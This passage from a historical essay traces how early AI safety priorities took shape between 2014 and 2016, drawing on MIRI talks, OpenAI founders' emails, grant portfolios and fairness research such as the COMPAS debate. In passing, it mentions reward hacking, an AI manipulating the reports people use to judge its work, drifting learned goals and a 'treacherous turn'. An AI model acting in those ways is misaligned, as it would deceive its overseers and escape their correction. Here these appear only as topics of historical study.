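The sequel, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, had a similar rule, and Conn (2017) posted only approved videos and slides in *Beneficial AI 2017*. In Puerto Rico, Bostrom had spoken on the road ahead for superintelligence safety research, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. At Asilomar, the Institute reports, he spoke about governance and about how open AI developers should be. He and his co-authors had recently published reports on openness and on technological races. He is only one speaker, but his change of subject is a sign that these topics were being discussed more openly by the end of the period.

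### A talk and the paper behind it

On 6 August 2016 Jessica Taylor presented MIRI's second agenda at the Effective Altruism Global conference, a few weeks after MIRI released it. The slides, a recording and an edited text survive. The MIRI slides also mention other sessions, including a workshop on logical induction straight afterwards and a talk on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the next day. Taylor gave another version of her talk at a colloquium that MIRI held with the Future of Humanity Institute.

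The talk has less detail than the paper on most of the agenda. Taylor grouped the agenda's eight problems under six headings and discussed at length only the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle a question.

One existing method keeps several models that all fit the data so far. If they roughly agree about a new case, the system answers, and if they differ by more than a set amount, it asks a person. This works only when one of the models is exactly right and the models are very simple. Taylor was trying to relax the first condition. Suppose the system starts with a prior *Q* over the possible rules, and the right prior, *P*, is unknown. The system is allowed to be wrong, but only up to a point:

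*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*

If *k* is 10, for example, the system must assign a probability of at least 2% to a rule whose true probability is 20%. Taylor had not finished this work, but early results suggested that a system could do fairly well under this assumption and still avoid catastrophic mistakes, at least in some settings. A talk can therefore show work in progress, which a list of open problems usually does not.

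Taylor also listed three assumptions behind the agenda, and the surviving versions differ on one of them. On the slides, artificial general intelligence "might be developed soon (in the next 20 years)". In the edited text that MIRI later posted, it is "likely" to arrive in the next couple of decades, though Taylor adds there that not all three assumptions need be true. A historian of MIRI's forecasts would therefore get a different answer from each version. The edited text is not a transcript, since it also refers to more recent work, so only the recording can settle which word Taylor used. The recording is also the only version that includes the audience's questions. One audience member asked whether a report that an AI writes to help people judge its work would be as open to manipulation as the work itself.

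The July agenda has nothing on developer races. In the talk, Taylor said that a safe system should ideally not need much more computing power than "competing systems". Taylor also hoped that AI built for limited tasks could prevent global catastrophes, after which people could work on more ambitious systems "under reduced time pressure". The first remark implies that others will be building AI at the same time. Competition rates only as "mentioned", because Taylor did not say who the competitors were or what they might do.

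Taylor also addressed the worry about omissions, arguing that several agendas with different starting points made the field less likely to "completely miss a key consideration" and that agreement between fairly independent approaches was a reason for confidence. The slides contain only the claim that having several agendas is useful. The argument is sound, but the agendas were less independent than Taylor hoped.

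### Interviews at the time, and approved notes

An interview can show why an author left something out. In August 2016 Dario Amodei discussed *Concrete Problems* on a podcast with Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk. According to Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but wanted problems he could test on real systems. He thought many of Bostrom's scenarios involved the same problems as the paper, but in a far more powerful machine, and he described his difference with the AI safety community as "more tactical".

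Ariel Conn, who introduced the conversation, said that researchers at the four White House symposia on AI that summer had often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Someone writing for that audience had a good reason to leave out distant dangers, whatever they thought of them privately.

Amodei also named fairness, economic effects and security as problems that other people were right to work on. Rivalry between developers never came up, although he had just moved from Google to OpenAI.

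Transcripts need checking as well. In this one, Amodei's explanation of reward hacking appears as part of Baum's question, so a careless reader would credit it to Baum. The punctuation also makes it look as if Paul Christiano was at Stanford and Jacob Steinhardt at OpenAI, but the paper lists Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford.

Funders' notes of conversations are another source. With the participants' consent, GiveWell published notes of its conversations with MIRI, and with Amodei and Steinhardt. Such notes are valuable because funders ask about things an author would not think to put in a paper, such as who else works on a problem or what more money would buy. But a person who must approve the notes can remove a rash forecast or a criticism of a colleague. If a subject is missing from the notes, the speaker may have raised it and later removed it.

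### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

The best evidence on rivalry comes from letters that the writers did not mean to publish. *OpenAI Email Archives*, on LessWrong, compiles emails between Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever from May 2015 onwards. The table lists the main points from the period and a letter from Hassabis.

| Date | Writer | Subject | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
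| 25 May 2015 | Altman | rivalry | If people are going to build AI anyway, someone other than Google should do it first |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | control | Where "the good of the world" is unclear, a board of five would decide how to use the technology |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman | control, openness | The board must consent before anyone releases technology that might endanger humanity |
| 8 December 2015 | Musk | control | The power of AI should not be too concentrated (draft of the public announcement) |
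| 2 January 2016 | Hassabis | openness | Giving AI away does not solve the safety problem and may increase the danger |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever | openness | OpenAI should share less of its science as advanced AI gets closer |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | rivalry, control | It would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won |
| 21 March 2016 | Brockman | control | Many AI agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check |

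Altman began his first email by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so he proposed joining a dangerous race with better intentions, through a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz as the board. A board of five seems at odds with the aim of keeping power out of the hands of a few, but neither Altman nor Musk remarked on this in the emails that followed.

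Competition soon affected OpenAI's ordinary decisions. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch, Altman asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, because he had heard that DeepMind would make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

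The exchange about openness is the closest to a research argument. Hassabis sent Musk a link to "Should AI Be Open?", a post from the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever summarised the post's argument for the others, which was that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He accepted that this was a reason to become less open later, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

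None of the four agendas has a topic on rivalry between developers, on who should control advanced AI or on how much developers should publish. MIRI's first agenda briefly mentioned the first two, but the agendas of June and July 2016, which came out months after the exchange with Hassabis, do not mention developer races. All three subjects reach the "argued" level in the founders' emails.

On 11 December 2015 Musk wrote to eight people, including John Schulman, that they were "outmanned and outgunned" by organisations they knew well. Schulman was a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, which came out six months later and did not mention races between developers. He certainly knew that developers were competing, at least for staff, so ignorance cannot explain the omission in his case. The paper covered only accidents that people could study by experiment, which explains it well enough.

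### How the emails became public

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission, and both sides released the letters that helped them. OpenAI (2024) published a first batch that March under the title *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. The company quoted Sutskever's email on openness to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to give everything away, but the quotation stopped just before the remark about recruitment. The full email was available with the post, but a reader of the main text alone would think Sutskever had discussed openness purely as a question of safety.

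In December, OpenAI (2024) published a second batch of emails, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It included the exchange of 20 November 2015 because Musk questions the non-profit structure in it. The same exchange contains Altman's plan for dangerous technology. Such incidental material is better evidence than the passages OpenAI quoted, because the company did not need it for its case.

The lawsuit also determined which subjects the released emails cover. It was about the company's structure and who would run it, so emails on those questions were worth releasing and emails on, say, reward hacking were not. The emails show that the founders thought about control, but we can't use them to estimate how much of their attention it got.

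Redactions can change a letter's value as a source. Readers of the 2024 releases could see that somebody had warned Musk about open-sourcing AI, but not who. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a document from the 2026 trial that names Hassabis as the writer. The name shows that the heads of two rival developers discussed this danger directly. It also gives readers a reason for caution, since Hassabis's company stood to gain if OpenAI published less. He mentioned "other important considerations" without listing them, so part of his argument is still unknown.

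A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* also noticed a small difference in wording between two copies of an email from Sutskever. In a court exhibit he writes of making a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", but OpenAI's own copy has "even the non-solicit agreement". The compiler, who had used AI to transcribe the documents, later checked every email against the originals and found one silently corrected typo and one missing message.

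Nearly all of these letters come from one side of the rivalry. Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of their claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). He remembered scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. Musk's letters are good evidence of his fears, but not of DeepMind's intentions.

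Most private letters from these years will never become public, so finding no letter about a problem is very weak evidence that someone had not considered it. Suppose someone who had considered a problem had a 90% chance of writing one letter about it, and the letter had a 5% chance of becoming public. Then *r* is 0.045, and finding no such letter lowers the probability that the person had considered the problem from 50% to 49%.

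One commenter on the archive made this mistake on a larger scale. The commenter had read leaked emails from similar organisations, found no careful discussion of aims in them, and concluded that even the most powerful people never hold such discussions. Another commenter replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, that both had met Bostrom at least once in 2015, and that Altman had published essays on the subject that year.

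### Recollections years later

People also describe these events in interviews, often a decade later. Musk has explained his break with Google co-founder Larry Page in more than one way. He told Tucker Carlson in an interview that OpenAI existed because Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough. The *New York Times* described a quarrel at a party where Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, an insult Musk later called "the last straw". His biographer Walter Isaacson dates the fight to 2013. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports that Musk said under oath in September 2025 that Page had ended the friendship because OpenAI hired Sutskever.

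These accounts could all be true, since a friendship can survive an insult and end over a job offer, but they suggest different motives. The rift is over the fate of humanity in the first two and over hiring in the last. A historian who had only the Carlson interview would have too simple a picture.

People also tend to remember whatever turned out to matter. In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) adds that in his view the plan had accelerated a race he hoped to slow down. Altman's email of May 2015 is consistent with the aim of offsetting Google, but the hope of slowing the race is harder to find in the letters. In February 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result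 within six to nine months. He may have hoped all along that a strong rival would make Google more careful, but by 2026 the race had visibly sped up, which made a wish to slow it much more attractive to remember.

In testimony under oath, a witness may only be agreeing to a lawyer's wording. When a lawyer asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether Google had been "by far the dominant player" in machine learning around 2015, Nadella said "I would say so, yeah". The phrase was the lawyer's, though the lawyer attributed it to Nadella. Nadella also said he could not specifically recall the state of DeepMind's breakthroughs at the time, and that admission makes him more credible than a witness who remembers everything.

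Musk spent three days on the witness stand at the 2026 trial, and the questioning cast some doubt on his version of events, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026). The jury rejected his lawsuit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Jurors decide legal claims, so a historian can't learn from the verdict which of the founders' fears were sincere.

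Recollections are most useful as leads. If a researcher says today that everyone worried about AI races in 2015, a historian can ask who else was there and look for a dated letter, slide or calendar entry. Without such a record, the claim is weak evidence, particularly if the researcher now wishes they had been worried.

### From a letter to a field

A single dated private letter can prove that its writer had considered a problem. For example, Altman's May 2015 email disproves any claim that nobody setting up an AI company was thinking about a race with Google.

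Private correspondence can't show that the field discussed a problem. Most of the OpenAI founders' emails went to two or three people, and Musk's message on the launch day went to only eight, with Altman copied. Evidence that an idea had spread further has to come from other sources. Some exists for the idea of openness, because the argument that Hassabis sent to Musk was already on a public blog.

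We also can't tell from a letter how hard its writer had thought. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure they were negotiating could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence. They admitted that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic. After two years of emails about keeping AI out of the wrong hands, they had not worked out who would control the AI their own company built.

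It is also doubtful that these emails belong in a corpus of AI safety thought. OpenAI had hardly any safety researchers at the time, and its founders wrote about rivalry mainly as competitors deciding on salaries, budgets and what to publish. A critic who believes that early AI safety neglected races can accept that the emails are all genuine and reply that the founders were taking part in a race that hardly anyone was studying.

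## Grant portfolios and funders' write-ups

Two charitable funders published enough about their decisions in 2015 and 2016 for a historian to work out where the money went and, in some cases, why. A grant is stronger evidence of priorities than a letter or a forum post, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another.

### The 2015 call for proposals

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The Institute offered about $6 million in a first round. Its call for that round, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), is dated December on the website, but initial proposals were due on 1 March 2015, so the text must come from the start of that year.

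The Institute wanted research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more powerful. It also wanted to pay for research that would not happen otherwise. It wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA or a company's research budget. As with MIRI's preference for uncrowded problems, a subject's small share of these grants may therefore mean that it already had money from elsewhere.

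Applicants could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project on any suitable subject. Research centres could ask for up to $1.5 million, but only to work on AI policy, including forecasting. The Institute referred applicants to its long survey for the fullest list of example questions. GiveWell listed the survey among its sources in August 2015, so a version existed months before January 2016, when the Institute says the survey first went online.

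Future of Life Institute (2015) reports that by the end of March about 300 applicants had asked for about $100 million in total, and the Institute had invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. Open Philanthropy later added $1,186,000. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams and a total of about $7 million.

Later accounts agree on the 37 winners but not on the total awarded. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, although the 37 amounts it lists add up to $6,704,830. A later page, the Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. A condition on Musk's gift may explain part of the difference. GiveWell reports that the Institute had to give out his money at $2 million a year for three years, so some would be left over if the panel chose one- or two-year projects. The figures below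 use the list of 37 amounts, which readers can add up themselves.

The year of a grant can also be ambiguous. The annual report shows the Institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on these grants, but the 2017 funding review counted hardly any of the grant money as spent that year. Both could be right, because the Institute paid first instalments before the teams had done much work.

### What the 37 grants paid for

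The table sorts the grants by subject, using the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. "Technical alignment" here means getting machines to learn and keep goals that people would accept.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share of money | In the four agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | 12 | $2,009,739 | 30% | a topic in all four |
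| Robustness, transparency and security | 7 | $1,259,581 | 19% | a topic in all four |
| Verification | 3 | $337,563 | 5% | a topic only in Russell and colleagues |
| Economics | 4 | $545,318 | 8% | a topic only in Russell and colleagues |
| Law | 1 | $116,974 | 2% | a topic only in Russell and colleagues |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | 2% | a topic only in Russell and colleagues |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% | no topic of its own |
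| Research ethics, education and meetings | 4 | $504,807 | 8% | mostly outside their scope |

One grant, for Nick Bostrom's policy centre, accounts for 22% of all the money. Without it, policy, strategy and forecasting would have only 6% of the remaining money. The group's share is also much smaller by number of grants, at five of the 37. The size of Bostrom's grant partly reflects the rules of the call, which did not allow any other subject to receive as much.

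Several projects could go in either of two categories. Ramana Kumar's counts as verification because Kumar planned to use software for formal proofs, but its subject, how an agent can trust an improved version of itself, comes from MIRI's first agenda. Stefano Ermon's counts as robustness, but Ermon promised certificates of accuracy like those in formal verification. Verification's share of the money ranges from 4% to 9%, depending on where these two projects go.

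A bigger uncertainty is how to classify the projects of Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, who all wanted to build ethical principles into machines. Their projects count as technical alignment here, but the Institute's call put machine ethics under law and ethics. Moving them there would reduce technical alignment's share from 30% to 20%. David Parkes's project counts as economics because it applies an economic theory, but it would coordinate AI systems.

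The Institute had very roughly expected to spend 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. The first three rows of the table come to 54%, close to the 50% expected for computer science. But the four grants that the Institute classed as conferences and education got only 7%. The Institute had said that the split would depend on the number and quality of applications, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that the panel cared less about education than planned.

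### Subjects the agendas lacked

Law, weapons and economics appear as topics only in the article by Russell and colleagues. The grants are not independent evidence that these subjects mattered to the field, because the Institute based its programme on an earlier version of that article.

Parkes's project is more informative. Parkes expected a future with a massive number of AI systems, owned by many different firms, individuals and governments, and received $200,000 to study how to make them work together well. The method was *mechanism design*, choosing rules under which each participant does best by acting in a way that also benefits the group. None of the agendas includes a topic on a world with many AI powers. Michael Wellman received the same amount to study an existing case, how automated traders affect the stability of financial markets. With these two grants, risks from several interacting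 AI systems reached the "prioritised" level in 2015, although neither project was about machines taking over from people.

Seth Herd received $98,400 to study a neural network model of how the brain directs behaviour. One question was about *motivational drift*, or how a system changes the motivations it was "initially given and trained on". This is close to the danger of learned goals, which none of the agendas covers. Herd also dealt with learning in neural networks more directly than Arbital's page on daemons did. But Herd asked whether the goals built into a system would stay stable, while the later worry was that ordinary training might produce a goal-seeking system that nobody had meant to build. Herd's summary describes tests already under way in a very simple environment, so the narrower problem of drift was being "worked on" by July 2015.

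The grants also show an early interest in machine learning failures. Thomas Dietterich, Fuxin Li, Percy Liang and Brian Ziebart received $711,049 between them for systems that could cope with unfamiliar conditions or recognise when they were probably wrong. Weld warned of "unintended, harmful side-effects" from systems that learn from rewards. A year later, *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, included both subjects among its five problems, so the field's interest in them began at least a year before that paper.

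None of the 37 summaries mentions a race between AI developers or harm to digital minds. We can infer little from the absence of races, because Bostrom's centre had a brief broad enough to include them, and a grant to a centre pays for whatever its staff later choose to study.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons for setting risks aside

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The copy of the 2015 GiveWell report on Coefficient Giving's site carries a warning that some of its content may be outdated, which is a problem for donors but not for historians.

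In that report, GiveWell discussed two main dangers. People might lose control of an advanced system, or governments or others might use one for war or social control. GiveWell thought the second danger was potentially as important as the first, and noted that neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute had made it a major focus. GiveWell was writing during the period, so its claim of an omission was not based on hindsight.

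Dario Amodei, one of the funder's scientific advisers, was especially concerned about AI that could run a country's military strategy. If one nation expected another to develop such a system, the prospect might upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggested this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to address. Ten months later he was the first author of *Concrete Problems*, which has a single question on deliberate misuse. The funder's report shows that he had thought about AI and war, which someone reading only the agenda might miss. His doubts about how to address the problem fit his preference for problems that were ready for experiments.

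GiveWell's staff also named unemployment and the legal and moral standing of AI systems as concerns they had "not examined closely". They called the report a shallow overview, and they typically spend a fixed amount of time on such studies, so the remark shows that they knew of these concerns and ran out of time, not that they thought them minor.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, gave fuller reasons in a 2016 post on the case for funding AI safety. He divided the risks into misuse, accidents and others, such as rising inequality as machines replace workers. He was less inclined to focus on the economic risks for three reasons:

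- They would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond.
- The damage would be less extreme, and less likely to be a global catastrophe.
- Other people were neglecting them somewhat less.

He added that this could easily change. A critic can test each of these reasons. For example, someone who expects AI to replace workers within a few years can dispute the first one, but if an agenda just leaves out unemployment, the critic has no stated reason to dispute.

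Karnofsky also warns in one sentence of his post that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might not take enough precautions. So a major funder's case for the field at least mentioned developer races.

Open Philanthropy's conversations sometimes covered risks that its write-ups did not. *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) records a question about computer security research that seemed unimportant at the time but might take decades and become important once AI was much more capable.

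When *Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended it as a guide to the research it would be "most excited to fund". It disclosed that four of the authors were its friends and technical advisers. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper on the Future of Life Institute's website and called its set of problems "comprehensive (though likely non-exhaustive)". The set was comprehensive only for accidents, and the Institute was also funding research on law, weapons and jobs at the time. Defining AI safety by these endorsements would therefore leave out work that the funders supported.

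### The MIRI grant of 2016

In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000, its largest grant to date, to study the questions in its two agendas. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, though a reader of the announcement would naturally assume that the funder thought well of both agendas.

The funder had asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, all on the first agenda. Two of the funder's technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

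Most reviewers found MIRI's work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems, so a critic who thinks MIRI worked on the wrong problems can cite an objection from 2016 rather than rely on hindsight.

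The reviews are weaker evidence about the quality of the work than they seem. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the papers. If MIRI was right, the verdict was about equally likely with or without real progress, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The funder had considered this but saw no compelling alternative.

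The funder gave several reasons for making a grant anyway. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so the funder's own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had been early to explain why it is hard to give a machine the right goals, and its unusual pessimism added to the variety of views in the field. The funder also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time. But it decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The size of the grant therefore does not measure how much the funder valued MIRI's agenda.

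The same caution applies to later grants. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years and repeated its earlier reservations in the announcement. It also listed reservations about the Future of Life Institute's plans when it gave the Institute $100,000 for general costs.

One of the funder's reservations about MIRI was that its way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on safety, because they feared being associated with MIRI. These researchers had a reason to keep similar worries about safety out of their papers, which also suggests a lower recording probability, *r*, for mainstream publications.

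These pages have the same weakness as approved notes of conversations, because staff at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute each reviewed the page about their own grant before publication.

### What a list of winners hides

About 260 of the 300 applicants to the 2015 programme received nothing, and GiveWell could not share their proposals. This makes it hard to learn anything from the absence of a grant. If five teams proposed to study the same danger, each with the average 12% chance of success, and the decisions were independent, there is a 52% chance that none of the five would appear in the list. With ten teams, the chance is 27%.

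Bostrom and the survey's compilers, for example, both discussed confining AI systems at length, but none of the 37 grants funded work on it. The panel turned down at least one group that had proposed such work. The list of grants shows either that confinement was not a priority for the panel or that the proposals were weak, but it doesn't show that researchers had lost interest.

Applicants also write what they think a funder wants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says the funder had become more concerned about proposals that addressed safety in name but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. A historian who sorts grants by title and summary, as in the table above, is therefore partly measuring how well applicants understood the call.

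The grant amounts are unreliable for a similar reason. According to GiveWell, the Institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, and three of those were above $98,000. The gap between Herd's grant and Parkes's, for example, may reflect how the two applicants read this advice more than what the panel thought of their subjects.

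The budget advice may have affected which subjects appear. Only two of the summaries, Li's and Kaj Sotala's, mention deep learning by name, and those two projects received 2% of the money. GiveWell noticed this gap at the time, though a critic could take it as evidence of a blind spot, since deep learning was transforming AI that year. GiveWell suggested that long application forms and small budgets might have led strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, but it had not been able to ask them.

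Grants also depend on who is available to do the work. Open Philanthropy estimated in its 2017 update that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. In 2016 Karnofsky wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to study how to prevent misuse, and saw major gaps. A funder facing such gaps may worry a great deal about a danger for years before anyone applies for money to study it.

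About eight of the 37 projects would have been below the bar for funding without Open Philanthropy's contribution. The funder does not identify them, so readers cannot tell which subjects depended on a single late donation.

Finally, too many of the same people worked on the grants and the agendas for the two to count as independent evidence. Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed proposals and argued for 11 of them to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought the ten would probably not have advanced without him. Dewey co-wrote the *AI Magazine* article with Russell and Tegmark, helped run the Institute's programme, and then moved to Open Philanthropy, where he assessed MIRI's agenda. The four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

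Some of the money went to people who wrote the agendas. Russell, Fallenstein, Christiano and Steinhardt led grants worth $730,777, or 11% of the total. GiveWell also disclosed many personal ties, including that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. When a problem is missing from both an agenda and the list of grants, the same few people may therefore have left it out of both. These connections don't show that the grant decisions were unfair.

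### An undated funding note

Christiano's *AI alignment topics* lists research that he hoped to fund, including how optimisation might "appear and behave" in AI systems and how to understand the inner workings of large models well enough to prevent a treacherous turn. If the note were from 2016, it would be good evidence that a funder had prioritised a problem very close to learned goals.

But Christiano's note has no date. He mentions logical induction without explaining it, and MIRI was still calling its paper on the subject new in October 2016. He probably wrote the note after that, when he could expect readers to know the term. He could have written it a little earlier, because he had reviewed the result for Open Philanthropy while it was still confidential. Nothing in the note shows how long after October 2016 he might have written it, so it cannot support a claim about what funders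 wanted in 2014–2016.

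## Whether fairness and AI ethics research counts as early AI safety

Of the four agendas, only *Concrete Problems* mentions discrimination by machine learning systems, in a list of related efforts. Yet during the same years lawyers, journalists and computer scientists, mostly outside institutes such as MIRI, were studying the subject closely. Discrimination was therefore either one of the field's best-studied problems or nearly ignored, depending on whether these people count as AI safety researchers.

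### Fairness research from 2014 to 2016

On 12 December 2014, eleven days before MIRI released its first agenda, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML, at a large machine learning conference in Montreal. They wanted to respond to a White House report from that year, which warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate unintentionally. NeurIPS's page for the workshop lists their questions, including how to make a system accurate without discriminatory bias and how to test whether an existing system complies with a policy.

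In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), one participant described a workshop as a meeting of people from law, computer science and policy. The blogger began studying these questions in 2011 and wrote that, "as far as I know", nobody else was thinking about them then. But computer scientists had published on discrimination in data mining by 2008, so even people inside a young field can be wrong about who came before them. The third workshop was held in New York on 18 November 2016. According to Nuit Blanche's *Videostream* (2016), a paper that claimed to infer criminality from photographs of faces appeared online the same day and caused outrage.

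The standard legal text was *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), which explained that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of the people whose past decisions it learns from, or find a useful pattern that reflects earlier exclusion. American employment law offers little protection against this. Without proof of intent, a rejected applicant must argue that the employer's method harms one group more than others. The employer can reply that the method predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. The essay first went online in August 2014, but Barocas and Selbst revised it until July 2016, so a historian shouldn't treat its current wording as evidence of what they thought in 2014.

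The best-known case came from journalism. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based on 137 questions, none of them about race. The reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

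Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. Its defenders could point out that a medium or high rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

That September, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. They set out three conditions:

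- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 60%, about 60% reoffend.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that no scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

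A simplified case with yes-or-no warnings shows why. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 400 in the second. In both groups, the warning flags 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who never reoffend. In the second, it flags 400 people, 160 of them wrongly, which is 27% of the 600 who never reoffend. The warning is equally reliable for both groups, but it wrongly flags a larger share of the people in the first who never reoffend.

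Another paper from that autumn, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), also studies bias in tools for predicting reoffending and cites the ProPublica investigation.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) looked for a practical remedy for discrimination. Telling a system to ignore race does not work, because other data can reveal it. Requiring a bank to lend to the same share of each group also fails, because the bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The requirement would also rule out a perfect predictor if the groups default at different rates.

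Their own criterion, *equalized odds*, compares people whose actual outcomes are the same. If *A* is a person's group, *Y* the true outcome and *Ŷ* the prediction, then

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires this only for the favourable outcome, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. An engineer can meet either criterion by adjusting a finished system's predictions, without retraining it. On the five-level scale, discrimination had clearly reached "worked on" by the end of 2016.

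### Crawford and Calo's blind spot

In October 2016 *Nature* published "There is a blind spot in AI research", a comment by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but that there were "no agreed methods" for assessing its lasting effects on people. They wanted researchers to study a system's whole social setting, including the history of its data, and to ask whether anyone should build it.

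Crawford and Calo's comment criticizes thinking about AI in general, including by companies and ethicists, though it is easy to misquote as a verdict on AI safety. They acknowledge earlier work on discrimination, citing Barocas and Selbst and the ProPublica investigation, and they call the next FAT/ML workshop a promising sign. But they thought that funders should be "investing much more" in such work and that fears about the future were distracting researchers from present risks.

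This seems at odds with Ariel Conn's report that researchers at the same White House events often wanted to discuss only short-term issues. Both accounts may be accurate, because Crawford and Calo were writing mainly about public debate when they said that hypothetical situations had dominated.

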